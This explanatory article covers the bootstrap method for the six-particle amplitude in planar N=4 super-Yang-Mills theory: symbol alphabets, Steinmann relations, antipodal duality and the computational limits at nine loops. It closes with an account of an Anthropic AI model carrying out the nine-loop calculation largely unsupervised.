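Someone who knows that a curve is a parabola needs only three points on it to work out its equation. Physicists find the six-particle amplitude in a similar way, with a method called the bootstrap. They write down the most general formula the amplitude could have, called an ansatz, with an unknown number in front of each term. They then use what they already know about the amplitude to find the numbers. *The Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap for N=4 Super Yang-Mills Amplitudes* (Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to the 1960s, when physicists tried to derive amplitudes from general principles alone.

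The method replaces loop integrals with linear equations. Each term of the ansatz is a polylogarithm multiplied by an unknown number, so any known property of the amplitude becomes a set of linear equations for those numbers. At L loops, physicists go through five steps:

1. List every function of weight 2L that the amplitude could contain.
2. Multiply each function by an unknown fraction and add up the results.
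3. Turn the known properties of the amplitude into equations for the fractions.
4. Solve the equations.
5. Test the solution against properties that played no part in finding it.

An early review, *Bootstrapping six-gluon scattering in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (2014), calls this strategy "very simple" for anyone who understands the space of functions. Most of the work goes into the first step. At one loop, where the weight is 2, the whole calculation fits on a page, so it can illustrate each condition in turn.

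### Integrability

Nine letters make 81 two-letter words, but most of these words are not the symbol of any function. For example, a function with the symbol u⊗v would have slope (log u)/v in the v direction and zero slope in the u direction. No such function exists, because if a function doesn't change as u changes, its slope in the v direction can't depend on u either.

Adding the word v⊗u solves the problem, because u⊗v + v⊗u is the symbol of log u log v. In general, a small step in u followed by a small step in v must change a function by the same amount as the two steps in the opposite order. This condition, called integrability, amounts to 26 equations for the nine letters, as Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2019) show in *The Cosmic Galois Group and Extended Steinmann Relations for Planar N=4 SYM*. The 81 two-letter words therefore yield 55 independent combinations that correspond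 to functions. In longer words, every pair of neighboring letters must satisfy the same equations.

### The first-entry condition

The first letter of a word shows where a function can jump. The logarithm of a positive number is unambiguous, but the logarithm of −2 can be 0.69 + iπ or 0.69 − iπ, depending on which way the path to −2 goes around zero in the complex plane. The difference between the two values is a discontinuity, and zero is the logarithm's branch point. To find the discontinuity of a longer polylogarithm at the symbol level, physicists keep only the words that start with the relevant letter, then remove that letter from each.

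An amplitude's discontinuities begin where a group of the colliding particles has just enough energy to produce real particles in the middle of the process. When all particles are massless, that energy is zero, so the branch points lie where one of the squared distances between the polygon's corners vanishes. The cross ratios u, v and w are made of these squared distances, so they can be first letters. A word starting with 1 − u would put a branch point at u = 1, where none of the distances has to vanish, so physicists discard it. They discard words starting with 1 − v, 1 − w or any of the y's for the same reason.

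This leaves 27 two-letter words, and integrability reduces them to nine functions:

Li₂(1 − 1/u), Li₂(1 − 1/v), Li₂(1 − 1/w)

log²u, log²v, log²w

log u log v, log v log w, log w log u

None of the nine contains a y. The first allowed function that does has weight 3.

### The Steinmann relations

The next condition concerns two discontinuities in a row. If particles 2, 3 and 4 have enough energy to produce real particles together, one can cut the diagram along the lines of those real particles, which separates 2, 3 and 4 from 5, 6 and 1. Another cut separates 3, 4 and 5 from 6, 1 and 2. Because these two cuts cross, the Steinmann relations forbid the discontinuity from one cut from itself having the discontinuity from the other. Othmar Steinmann derived the relations in 1960, and they hold in any quantum field theory.

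To apply them, physicists use the letters

a = u/(vw), b = v/(uw), c = w/(uv)

instead of u, v and w. Each of the original cross ratios contains two of the distances that belong to groups of three particles, but in a, b and c all but one of these distances cancel. The letter a contains only the distance for particles 2, 3 and 4, and b only the one for 3, 4 and 5. Since each discontinuity removes a letter from the front of a word, the Steinmann relations forbid words that begin with two different letters from the set a, b, c.

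In the one-loop example, the six products of log u, log v and log w can be rewritten as products of log a, log b and log c. The mixed product log a log b is forbidden because its symbol is a⊗b + b⊗a, and the other two mixed products are forbidden for the same reason. The three squares are allowed, because the symbol of log²a contains only a⊗a. The three dilogarithms are also allowed, because the symbol of Li₂(1 − 1/u) is u⊗((1 − u)/u), whose second letter is not a, b or c, so six functions remain.

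The example also shows that multiplying two allowed functions, log a and log b, can give a forbidden one. The way physicists divide out the infinite part of the amplitude therefore matters, because the BDS formula contains an exponential of the one-loop function, and an exponential contains products. The complete amplitude satisfies the Steinmann relations, but neither the BDS formula nor the remainder function R does so by itself. The function E does, so Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues switched to it in *Bootstrapping a Five-Loop Amplitude Using Steinmann Relations* (2016).

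### The extended Steinmann relations

In the amplitudes already computed through five loops, physicists found that a, b and c never appear next to one another anywhere in a word. The original Steinmann relations explain this only for the first two letters. The rule for all positions is called the extended Steinmann relations.

A physical argument supports the rule but does not prove it. Following an amplitude around its branch points gives many versions of it, and the Steinmann relations should hold in each. Going around a branch point adds a discontinuity, whose symbol is made of the original words with their front letters removed. A pair of letters in the middle of a word can therefore come to the front, where the original relations apply.

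Caron-Huot and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the number of independent symbols that survive at each weight.

| Weight | First entry and integrability | With Steinmann | With extended Steinmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 75 | 29 | 26 |
| 6 | 643 | 134 | 98 |
| 8 | 5,897 | 562 | 340 |
| 10 | not computed | 2,192 | 1,085 |
| 12 | not computed | 8,240 | 3,224 |

At weight 8, there are about 43 million possible words, but they combine into only 340 acceptable symbols. Without the Steinmann relations, there would be more than seventeen times as many symbols.

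### Adding the constants

A symbol omits constants, so physicists also have to decide which constants to allow. Each one they add makes the problem larger, because it can multiply every function of lower weight. Through weight 12, there are 47 candidates, all related to sums such as 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, but Caron-Huot and colleagues found that they needed only five as separate entries in the list, the even powers of π from π⁴ to π¹². At weight 6, this turns 98 symbols into 105 functions. Six of the seven additional functions are the weight-2 functions multiplied by π⁴, and the seventh is π⁶.

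The list is this short only because the definition of E includes the factor ρ. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, written ζ₃, is about 1.202 and has weight 3. It never appears alone among the amplitude's weight-3 functions when u = v = w = 1. A mathematical rule called the coaction principle then implies that ζ₃² should not appear at weight 6. But with the older definition of E, the three-loop amplitude at this point contained 8ζ₃². Physicists moved this number into ρ, and later did the same with similar numbers at higher loops. Dividing by ρ keeps ζ₃² and its products with other functions off the list.

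Nobody has proved that the coaction principle holds for these amplitudes. Physicists assume it because it has held in the cases they have checked. They assume the nine-letter alphabet for the same reason.

### Relabeling and the last letter

The six particles have an order around the edge of the diagram, but it doesn't matter which one is number 1 or which way the count runs. Moving every label along by one turns u into v, v into w and w into u. Reversing the direction swaps two of them. The MHV function E must therefore stay the same under any permutation of u, v and w. It must also equal its mirror image, in which each y becomes 1/y.

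In the one-loop example, the three dilogarithms must now share one coefficient, and the three squares another. The ansatz becomes

p [Li₂(1 − 1/u) + Li₂(1 − 1/v) + Li₂(1 − 1/w)] + q [log²a + log²b + log²c]

with two unknown numbers, p and q.

The condition on the last letter comes from supersymmetry. One of the theory's supersymmetry operations acts on the amplitude like a derivative, and it relates the six-particle amplitude at L loops to an integral over the seven-particle amplitude at L − 1 loops. For certain combinations of derivatives this integral is zero, so those derivatives of the six-particle amplitude are zero too. Since a derivative acts on the last letter of a word, that letter can only be (1 − u)/u, (1 − v)/v, (1 − w)/w or one of the three y's.

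The dilogarithms pass because their words end in (1 − u)/u and its counterparts. The squares fail because the word for log²a ends in the letter a. So q = 0, and only p is left.

### The collinear limit

Physicists find p by looking at a special case where they already know the amplitude. When two neighboring particles fly in the same direction, they behave like a single particle with their combined momentum. The six-particle amplitude then becomes the five-particle amplitude times a standard factor, and the BDS formula gives the five-particle amplitude at every loop order. In this limit, the cross ratio v goes to 0 and the sum of the other two, u + w, goes to 1.

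At one loop, E must approach

−½ log²v − ½ log²(u/w) − π²/3

in this limit. The sum of the three dilogarithms approaches exactly this expression, so p = 1, and the answer is E₁, the one-loop function that physicists had already obtained by other means. Along the way, the number of unknowns fell from nine to six, two, one and zero. Caron-Huot and colleagues had counted 10, 7, 3, 2 and 0 in 2016, because they still included π²/6 as a separate weight-2 function.

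The example had more conditions than it needed. Even without the last-letter condition, the collinear limit would have removed the squares, because they leave a term proportional to log v log(uw) that doesn't belong in the limit. The relabeling symmetry and the collinear limit are also enough to find the MHV amplitude at two loops. No allowed function of weight 4 vanishes in all three collinear limits (one for each cross ratio that can go to zero), so at most one candidate can have the right limits.

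### The high-energy limit

From five loops on, some candidates vanish in the collinear limits, so physicists need other information, and one source is the multi-Regge limit. In this limit, two gluons collide at very high energy and produce four gluons with widely separated speeds along the beam. The cross ratio u goes to 1, and v and w go to zero at the same rate as 1 − u.

Taken directly, this limit would give nothing new, because the remainder function simply vanishes. To describe the real collision, physicists must first take u once around zero in the complex plane, which adds discontinuities. The amplitude then grows with powers of a large logarithm. Schematically, it behaves like

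Φ × s^ω

where s stands for 1/√(vw), which becomes very large, and ω is a series in the coupling that starts at one loop. Expanding the power gives

s^ω = 1 + ω log s + ½ω² log²s + …

The log² s term contains ω². Each factor of ω accounts for at least one loop, so at a given loop order this term depends only on the parts of ω from lower orders. The same is true for higher powers of log s. Physicists can therefore use known amplitudes to predict part of the next one. Together with the earlier conditions, these predictions determine the amplitude through five loops without outside information.

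The terms with one power of log s or none cannot be predicted this way. Physicists have since found formulas for these terms that hold at every loop order, and they can use the formulas as further conditions or as checks.

### The flux-tube expansion

The other source of information is the region around the collinear limit. In the planar theory, the MHV amplitude is equivalent to a Wilson loop, as Arkani-Hamed and colleagues explain. The loop describes the effect of carrying a color charge around the polygon formed by the particles' momenta. The field between two sides of the polygon acts like a tube along which disturbances can travel.

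Near the collinear limit, the cross ratio that goes to zero equals T²/(1 + T²), where T is small. A single disturbance in the tube contributes terms proportional to T, and two disturbances, or two gluons bound together, contribute terms proportional to T². Physicists have exact formulas for the energy and momentum of these disturbances at any coupling strength. They can expand these formulas to any loop order they need and compare the result with the ansatz, one power of T at a time.

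In principle, this supplies an unlimited number of conditions. But each further power of T is harder to calculate, and expanding the ansatz to the same accuracy is harder still. Physicists therefore leave these conditions until last, when few unknowns remain.

### How many unknowns remain

Caron-Huot and colleagues counted the unknowns left in the MHV amplitude after imposing each condition. The first row below already includes the first-entry condition, integrability, the extended Steinmann relations and the constants.

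| Condition | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed functions | 6 | 27 | 105 | 372 | 1,214 | 3,692 |
| Relabeling and mirror symmetry | 2 | 7 | 22 | 66 | 197 | 567 |
| Last letter | 1 | 4 | 11 | 30 | 85 | 236 |
| Collinear limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Multi-Regge limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flux tube, terms with T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
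| Flux tube, terms with T² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure 3,692 may be off by one, and the table leaves out up to three unknowns from ρ at the higher loop orders. Once a column reaches zero, every condition further down it is a check on the result. If the list of functions had been missing something needed for the amplitude, the equations would very probably have contradicted one another.

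At six loops, one unknown coefficient remained almost to the end. It multiplied a function, called Z, that vanishes in the collinear and multi-Regge limits and contributes nothing at the first power of T. Every word in the symbol of Z ends in a y. No function equal to its own mirror image has this property below weight 12, so the problem had never come up before. The term in which T² multiplies the fourth power of log T fixed the coefficient. Only the pair of bound gluons contributes to that term.

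A similar function was left over at seven loops, where expanding the ansatz to order T² was very demanding, so the physicists looked instead at the point where u, v and w all go to zero. At lower loops, the remainder function had never grown faster there than the square of a logarithm, but this leftover function grew like log⁶u log⁴v log⁴w, a product of fourteen logarithms. They chose its coefficient to cancel this growth and then confirmed the choice with the flux-tube terms.

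The function Z also exposed a weakness of the method. Physicists had used results through four loops to conjecture a relation between the MHV amplitude at each loop order and the NMHV amplitude one loop lower, and the relation held at five loops. If they had imposed it as a condition at six loops, it would have fixed the coefficient of Z. The answer would have been unique, with the right symmetries and the right behavior in the collinear and multi-Regge limits, but it would have been wrong. A unique solution therefore does not guarantee that all the conditions were true, and physicists need tests that are sensitive to every function in the ansatz.

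### Why the linear algebra is the bottleneck

Physicists have at most a few hundred unknowns when they impose the limits, which a laptop can handle. Building the list of functions is much harder. They build it one weight at a time, attaching each letter to the end of every symbol of the previous weight and working out which combinations satisfy the conditions on neighboring letters. They only need to check the new last pair, because the earlier pairs passed at lower weights.

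To get from weight 11 to weight 12, for example, they attach each of nine letters to each of the 1,887 symbols of weight 11, which gives 16,983 unknown coefficients. Integrability and the extended Steinmann relations impose 29 conditions on the last two letters. Each condition must hold separately for each of the 1,085 symbols of weight 10 that can precede those letters, so there are 31,465 equations. The solutions are the 3,224 symbols of weight 12. As a table, the system has about 534 million entries, nearly all zero.

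By this point, the number of symbols is growing about 1.7-fold with each weight. If growth continued at close to that rate, constructing the nine-loop amplitude directly at weight 18 would involve several hundred thousand unknowns. To reduce the numbers, physicists treat functions that change sign under mirror reflection separately from those that don't, and at the amplitude's own weight they attach only the six letters allowed at the end.

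A system with mostly zero entries is called sparse. Computers can store it compactly by recording only the nonzero entries. But the standard method for solving it, Gaussian elimination, subtracts multiples of one equation from others to remove the unknowns one by one. Each subtraction can turn zeros into nonzero entries, so the system may grow too large for the computer's memory.

Ordinary decimal arithmetic is no help, because rounding can destroy solutions. The equations

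x/3 + y/7 = 0 and 7x + 3y = 0

are the same equation, since multiplying the first by 21 gives the second. They have infinitely many solutions. But if a computer rounds 1/3 to 0.333 and 1/7 to 0.143, the two equations no longer match exactly, and the only solution left is x = y = 0. In the bootstrap, an error like this would remove a function from the list, possibly one that the amplitude needs. Exact fractions avoid the problem, but they become unwieldy during elimination. Adding 1/7 and 1/11 already gives a denominator of 77, and after thousands of such steps the numerators and denominators can become extremely long.

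### Arithmetic modulo a prime

Physicists keep the numbers small by calculating with remainders. They choose a prime number and replace every result with its remainder after division by that prime. Every number then stays smaller than the prime, and equations that were equivalent remain so.

This arithmetic can also represent fractions. With the prime 101, ½ becomes 51, because 2 × 51 is 102, which leaves remainder 1. ¾ becomes 26, because 4 × 26 is 104, which leaves 3. To recover the fraction from 26, one multiplies it by 1, 2, 3 and so on until the remainder is small. The fourth multiple leaves 3, so the fraction is ¾. No other fraction with a numerator and denominator of 7 or less gives 26.

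Longer fractions require a larger prime, or several primes whose results the computer combines. Dixon (2026) describes the same procedure for collider calculations: translate the equations into remainders, solve them by Gaussian elimination and reconstruct the fractions, often from more than one prime. Using a second prime also guards against mistaking a nonzero multiple of the first prime for zero.

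General-purpose mathematics programs were enough to build the list of functions through weight 11. Caron-Huot and colleagues used more specialized software for weights 12 and 13, and wrote their own C++ program, which worked with remainders, for the MHV functions at weight 14. They also chose the functions at each weight so that the equations contained only whole numbers, and used an algorithm to make those numbers smaller and more of them zero. A poor choice at one weight makes every later weight harder. Dixon and Liu warn that some of the weight-11 functions involve fractions with large denominators, so anyone who solves the equations with remainders has to take extra care when converting the results back to fractions.

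## How did physicists get from three loops to eight, and why did they stop there?

Between 2011 and 2023, physicists used the bootstrap to take the six-particle MHV amplitude from three loops to eight. Lance Dixon took part in every step.

| Year | Loops | Physicists | New idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3 | Dixon, Drummond, Henn | An ansatz for the symbol, spelled with nine letters |
| 2014 | 4 | Dixon, Drummond, Duhr, Pennington | Flux-tube formulas valid at any coupling |
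| 2016 | 5 | Caron-Huot, Dixon, McLeod, von Hippel | The Steinmann relations |
| 2019 | 6 and 7 | Caron-Huot, Dixon, Dulat, von Hippel, McLeod, Papathanasiou | The extended Steinmann relations and the coaction principle |
| 2023 | 8 | Dixon, Liu | Antipodal duality |

### From three loops to seven

Physicists had reached two loops by laboriously doing the integrals. In 2010 Vittorio Del Duca, Claude Duhr (who has no connection to the AI model) and Vladimir Smirnov published the result as a formula seventeen pages long. A few months later, Anastasia Volovich and three colleagues translated it into a symbol, which contained only nine letters, and found an equivalent formula a few lines long.

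Dixon, James Drummond and Johannes Henn guessed that the same nine letters would be enough at three loops, which let them write an ansatz for the symbol without drawing any diagrams. They fixed all but two of its coefficients using what was then known about the region near the collinear limit. Simon Caron-Huot and He Song, whose group would work on nine loops in 2026, soon found the last two with an equation based on supersymmetry. A symbol omits some constants, and Dixon, Drummond, von Hippel and Jeffrey Pennington determined these in 2013 when they worked on the complete function.

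The four-loop calculation required more information about the region near the collinear limit. Benjamin Basso, Amit Sever and Pedro Vieira supplied it in 2013 with their formulas for disturbances in the flux tube.

From five loops on, the main difficulty was the length of the list of candidate functions. The Steinmann relations shortened it enough to reach five loops, and the extended relations and the coaction principle shortened it enough to reach six and seven. The calculations were done on modest computers. Von Hippel recalls on 4gravitons that he used to run calculations overnight on a cluster of twenty machines, while Dixon, with a laptop and a faster program, was far ahead of him.

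The eight-loop amplitude has weight 16, and the list of functions was complete only through weight 11. Dixon and Yu-Ting Liu started from a simpler quantity that physicists had already calculated at eight loops, rather than extending the list.

### The three-gluon form factor

A form factor describes particles that come out of a source instead of a collision. The source, which physicists call an operator, supplies energy and momentum but carries no color. In the three-gluon form factor, the source produces three gluons, much as a Higgs boson can decay into three. The N=4 version of this form factor matches the most intricate part of the QCD formula for Higgs production.

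The form factor is simpler than the six-particle amplitude because it has fewer variables. For each pair of gluons, physicists take the squared energy of the pair, measured by an observer for whom their momenta cancel, and divide it by the same quantity for all three gluons. The three resulting fractions x₁, x₂ and x₃ always add up to 1, so only two are independent. The symbol needs six letters:

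A₁ = x₁/(x₂x₃) and B₁ = (1 − x₁)/x₁

together with A₂, A₃, B₂ and B₃, which follow the same pattern.

Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrapping a Stress-Tensor Form Factor through Eight Loops*, took this quantity from five loops to eight. To do so, they assumed that patterns in the lower-loop results hold at every loop order, although they could not derive these patterns from the physics of the form factor. For example, B₁ never appears next to B₂, and A₁ never appears next to B₁.

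Physicists also found rules for how the words end. Once they know the answer at L loops, they can read off which combinations of the last L letters occur. Those combinations stay the same at higher loops, so each answer makes the next loop easier to set up. There are about 1.7 million ways to choose the last eight letters of a word, but only 279 independent combinations appear in the form factor.

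The physicists took advantage of this by building the words from both ends. At eight loops, they had 1,290 combinations for the first eight letters and 289 candidates for the last eight, giving about 373,000 possible pairings. They gave each pairing an unknown coefficient and required the letters on either side of the join to obey the neighbor rules. This was the most demanding part of the calculation. They solved the equations with remainders, using software for sparse systems.

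After that, few unknowns were left in the symbol. The table shows how many remained after each condition.

| Condition | 6 loops | 7 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling symmetry and known endings | 86 | 191 | 191 |
| Limit on repeated discontinuities | 75 | 171 | 164 |
| Collinear limit | 19 | 70 | 6 |
| Flux tube, highest power of log T | 12 | 56 | 0 |
| Flux tube, next power | 0 | 36 | 0 |
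| Flux tube, third power | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The physicists needed less flux-tube information to determine the eight-loop symbol than the seven-loop one. They suspected that the seven-loop result had revealed an unusually large number of new rules for endings. The eight-loop result revealed a similar number, so they expected to need as little flux-tube information for nine loops as for eight.

### Antipodal duality

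When the eight-loop form factor was finished, the same four physicists noticed that its symbol, read backwards, resembled that of the six-particle amplitude. They published this first, in December 2021. Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues (2021), in *Folding Amplitudes into Form Factors*, call the relation antipodal duality, after the antipode, a mathematical operation that reverses the words of a symbol. If F is the finite part of the form factor, the duality reads

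E(u, v, w) = S[F(x₁, x₂, x₃)] where Δ = 0

at each loop order. S is the antipode, and Δ is the combination of cross ratios that vanishes on the surface where the y letters drop out. The cross ratios follow from the form factor's variables:

u = x₂x₃ / [(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)]

v = x₁x₃ / [(1 − x₁)(1 − x₃)]

w = x₁x₂ / [(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)]

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all ⅓, for instance, then u, v and w are all ¼, which is a point on the surface. In terms of letters, the translation is

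A₁ → (1 − u)/u and B₁ → √a

and likewise A₂ and B₂ go with v and b, and A₃ and B₃ with w and c. As before, a is u/(vw), b is v/(uw) and c is w/(uv).

The one-loop form factor has six words. One of them is

−A₁⊗B₂

Reversing it gives −B₂⊗A₁, and translating the letters gives −√b⊗((1 − u)/u). A square root inside a word becomes a factor of ½, because the logarithm of √b is half the logarithm of b. The result is

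−½ b⊗((1 − u)/u)

A second word, −A₁⊗B₃, gives the same thing with c in place of b. Their sum contains the product bc, which equals 1/u², so the two words combine into

u⊗((1 − u)/u)

This is the symbol of Li₂(1 − 1/u), the first term of the one-loop amplitude. The other four words give the terms with v and w. The antipode also flips the sign of any word with an odd number of letters, but these words always have an even number.

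In 2021 physicists knew the six-particle amplitude through seven loops, so Dixon and colleagues could test the duality that far. It held at every loop order, including the seventh, where the form factor's symbol has 92,954,568 words. The duality also explained some of the rules they had observed but not explained. For example, the rule that B₁ can't appear next to B₂ becomes the rule that a can't appear next to b, which is one of the extended Steinmann relations.

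Nobody knows a physical reason for the duality. The first letter of a word shows where a function can jump, and the last letter determines its slope, so reversing the words turns the jumps of one quantity into the slopes of the other. The physicists called this relation "doubly bizarre". Dixon and Liu report that the duality follows from a similar one that relates the four-particle form factor to itself, but physicists had directly established this second duality only at two loops.

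The duality doesn't predict terms that contain a factor of iπ, including those with π², because the antipode of iπ is undefined. It also covers only the surface where Δ is zero, while the amplitude depends on three independent cross ratios. On this surface, particles on opposite sides of the diagram have equal and opposite momenta when all six are treated as outgoing. If three are actually incoming, the same three momenta go in and come out.

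### From the surface to the full amplitude

Dixon and Liu began by reversing the eight-loop form factor. Its symbol has 1.67 billion words, so they split it into parts by the last three letters of each word and used its symmetry to avoid repeating work. The largest part still had 95 million words. As a check, they counted the words again after the reversal and got the same total.

The reversed symbol lacked every word that contains a y, because each y equals 1 on the surface. To recover these words, Dixon and Liu undid five integrations, which reduced the amplitude to 424 functions of weight 11. The duality gave them 108 of these functions, those for which none of the last five letters is a y, but only on the surface. This was enough because, at weight 11, any allowed function of the relevant kind that is zero everywhere on the surface is zero everywhere. Knowing one of these functions on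 the surface therefore determined it for all values of u, v and w.

They then used the rules for neighboring letters to find the other 316 functions. One of the integrability equations, for example, requires u followed by y_u to occur exactly as often as y_u followed by u, so they could use a known function containing one pair to learn about an unknown function containing the other. Solving for everything at once would have involved 236,175 unknowns. Dixon and Liu instead worked in five layers, according to how many y's came at the end of the words and in which positions. They solved most of the layers with ordinary fractions. The last layer, in which the final letter is a y, had 58,128 unknowns, which they solved for using remainders modulo several primes.

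Three coefficients were still free, all of them for functions like Z, which had caused trouble at six loops. The words in these functions all end in a y, so the functions vanish on the surface. A formula for the amplitude near the point where u, v and w are all zero, valid at every loop order, fixed two of them. The third remained free until the constants were determined.

Restoring the constants introduced 53,033 more unknowns at weight 11. The neighbor rules and the relabeling symmetry reduced these to 65, the collinear limit to 17, and the behavior near zero to two. Dixon and Liu removed one by requiring that the constants add no new independent functions, and needed one term from the flux-tube expansion to remove the other. They then found the remaining constants at weights 12 to 16 by comparing the amplitude along lines where it has a simple form.

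This calculation depended on an unproved duality that physicists had never tested at eight loops. But if the duality had failed there, Dixon and Liu very probably could not have extended the reversed symbol off the surface while satisfying all the conditions. The finished amplitude also agreed with flux-tube and high-energy predictions that they had not used to construct it.

### Why nine loops looked out of reach

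To repeat the procedure at nine loops, physicists first needed the nine-loop form factor, whose words have eighteen letters. The eight-loop result supplies the 279 combinations for the last eight letters, and Dixon and colleagues had counted 6,654 for the first ten. Pairing them in every possible way gives about 1.86 million unknowns, five times as many as at eight loops. 新智元 puts the number at 1.85 million and reports that the system was too large for a computer's memory.

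In the worst case, elimination fills the table of equations with nonzero numbers. A square table with 1.86 million rows has 3.4 trillion entries, which take up about 14 terabytes at four bytes each. The eight-loop table would take up a little over half a terabyte. From eight loops to nine, the number of arithmetic steps grows even faster than the table, about 120-fold, because it rises with the cube of the number of unknowns. Real systems are sparse enough to need less than this, but how much less depends on how well the programmer organizes the elimination.

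The later steps also grow. The symbol on the surface is about eighteen times as long at nine loops as at eight. Moving off the surface would require either undoing seven integrations instead of five or extending the list of functions from weight 11 to weight 13. If the list kept growing about 1.7-fold per weight, extending it would roughly triple the 236,175 unknowns.

Bootstrapping the amplitude directly looked no better. Dixon and Liu had avoided this even at eight loops, because starting from the form factor left them far fewer equations to solve. They had also avoided flux-tube terms with two disturbances, which they called "computationally difficult". At nine loops, physicists would have to extend the list from weight 11 to weight 17, where it would contain about 45,000 symbols, before they could write down the ansatz.

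The calculation is also fragile, since every weight is built on the ones below it. 新智元 compares it to a house of cards that one wrong sign can bring down. According to the same report, Dixon's group had been stuck on nine loops since 2023 and was training neural networks to predict results at higher loops. Meanwhile, Dixon applied the bootstrap to other quantities, and in December 2025 presented a different form factor, also at eight loops.

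### Ten and twelve loops: a different record

Physicists had already gone beyond nine loops in a different kind of calculation. In 2016 Jacob Bourjaily, Paul Heslop and Vuong-Viet Tran found the integrand of the four-particle amplitude in the same planar theory at ten loops. In 2025 Bourjaily, He Song and two colleagues reached twelve loops, where a single rule fixed all but three of about 22 million coefficients.

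An integrand is the expression to be integrated, and it can be much simpler than the result. For example, e^(−t²) takes only a few symbols to write, but its integral can't be written as a combination of ordinary functions such as powers, logarithms and exponentials. To find an integrand, physicists draw all the diagrams of a certain type and work out the number that multiplies each one. They then have forty integrations left to do at ten loops and forty-eight at twelve.

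The BDS formula already gives how the four-particle amplitude depends on the momenta, so physicists don't need to integrate these expressions to work that out. They have no such complete formula for six particles.

The bootstrap produces the integrated function without using an integrand. Physicists can put in values for the cross ratios u, v and w and get a number. When all three equal 1, for example, the eight-loop coefficient of E is about −47.7 million.

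## What did Claude do, and what did it cost?

Liam Fitzpatrick and Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, the Anthropic physicists who took up von Hippel's challenge, left nearly all the work to Claude. They described the problem in one sentence and let the model run for several days, largely unsupervised, according to 张梦然's (2026) article *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Claude calculated the amplitude by two different methods for a few thousand dollars in total.

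### The model and the prompt

The physicists ran Claude Fable 5.1 inside Claude Science. 新智元 calls Fable 5.1 the strongest publicly available model, although it was released a few days after the calculation. On 4gravitons, von Hippel stressed that it was not an internal model. He expected other scientists to try similar problems with it soon and to find out quickly if Anthropic had exaggerated. He doubted that the company could have done the calculation six months earlier.

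In the prompt, the physicists asked Claude to compute the six-particle, or hexagon, amplitude of planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops. They didn't suggest a method, specify which helicities they wanted, or say whether the symbol would be enough without the constants. To a specialist, though, the word "hexagon" is a strong hint about the method. It refers to the six-sided polygon formed by the particles' momenta, and physicists call the functions in the ansatz "hexagon functions". Searching for that term soon leads to the papers by Dixon and his collaborators that explain the bootstrap. Such papers can be in a language model's training data, or the model can look them up as it works.

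One of the physicists then told Claude that he was going to sleep and would be away for several hours. He asked it to keep calculating unless he told it to stop, and to report its progress every four to six hours. Without an instruction like this, an agent often stops and waits for a reply when it finishes a stage or has a question, so it could sit idle for most of the night.

At that rate, Claude would have produced four to six reports a day, so the physicists could follow the calculation and step in if it went wrong. 张梦然 writes that after the opening prompt, the physicists asked only for these reports. They also had no help from the people who knew the problem best. AI companies had mostly talked to an academic before trying to solve a problem in that person's field, and von Hippel had expected Anthropic to do the same. He was "more than a little blindsided" to learn that it had contacted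 Dixon only afterwards.

This account of the supervision comes from Anthropic. Von Hippel had not seen the logs, which would contain every message and program. He believed the physicists because they could look up details on the spot when he asked and their description roughly matched what he expected Claude Science could do.

### The direct bootstrap

Claude did one of its calculations by directly bootstrapping the six-particle amplitude, as Caron-Huot and colleagues had done up to seven loops. It wrote the programs in the programming language Python with SymPy, a free library for algebra. SymPy can keep numbers such as ⅓ and √2 exact, while an ordinary calculator would round them.

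By a rough estimate, a program that follows the published recipe at nine loops has to extend the list of allowed functions to about 45,000 symbols at weight 17. Attaching the six letters that can end a word then gives about 270,000 unknown coefficients. The rules for neighboring letters and the relabeling and mirror symmetries remove most of them. At lower loop orders, the number of surviving candidates grew about 2.8-fold with each loop, so about 5,000 would be left at nine loops. The program would then use the collinear limit, the high-energy limit and the flux tube to fix the rest.

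Python is a surprising choice for a calculation of this size because it is often tens of times slower than C++ at this kind of arithmetic. Caron-Huot and colleagues had written their own C++ program for the seven-loop MHV functions. But Python is easier to write and correct, and a slow program can still finish in time if it runs on enough processors. Bootstrap equations can be divided among processors, which can work on different symmetry classes or different primes at the same time.

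新智元 puts the computing for the direct route at the equivalent of 96 processors running for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours. A sixteen-core desktop computer would need about six weeks to do the same work. Some theoretical physicists use far more. Von Hippel reported on 4gravitons that Piotr Tourkine, speaking at the field's 2026 summer conference, quoted 100,000 processor-hours for a single calculation with a different kind of bootstrap, which physicists run on supercomputers.

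### The route through the form factor

For the other calculation, Claude used the method that Dixon and Liu had used to reach eight loops, which turns the three-gluon form factor into the amplitude through antipodal duality. Nobody had published the nine-loop form factor, so Claude had to find it first.

Claude calculated the amplitude without computing any Feynman integrals. According to 新智元, it turned the problem into a very large system of equations and solved it using only whole numbers, which avoided rounding errors. It could also check the result by repeating the calculation with several large primes. For example, the fraction ¾ becomes 26 with the prime 101 and 78 with 103. If both answers convert back to ¾, an accidental error in one of the runs is very unlikely.

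The first obstacle was that the method physicists had used at eight loops produces too many equations at nine to fit in memory. Claude used antipodal duality to guess part of the answer and combined this with the symmetry of the form factor, which cut the number of unknowns from about 1.85 million to 76,000.

The duality can help at this stage because it reverses the words. The last letters of a form factor word become the first letters of an amplitude word. Physicists know a great deal about how amplitude words can begin, and they can translate this into rules for how form factor words end. Similarly, the rules for how amplitude words end limit how form factor words can begin. A program that applies such rules before setting up the equations never has to store the combinations they forbid.

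The three gluons can be relabeled in six ways without changing the form factor, so imposing this symmetry at the start would leave roughly one unknown in six, or about 310,000. The duality, perhaps with other restrictions, must have produced the remaining reduction, which is about fourfold.

The table compares the systems in the worst case, in which elimination leaves no zeros.

| System | Unknowns | Memory | Arithmetic, compared with eight loops |
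|---|---|---|---|
| Eight loops, as physicists solved it | 373,000 | 560 gigabytes | 1 |
| Nine loops, same method | 1.85 million | 14 terabytes | 120 times as much |
| Nine loops, Claude's version | 76,000 | 23 gigabytes | about 1/120 |

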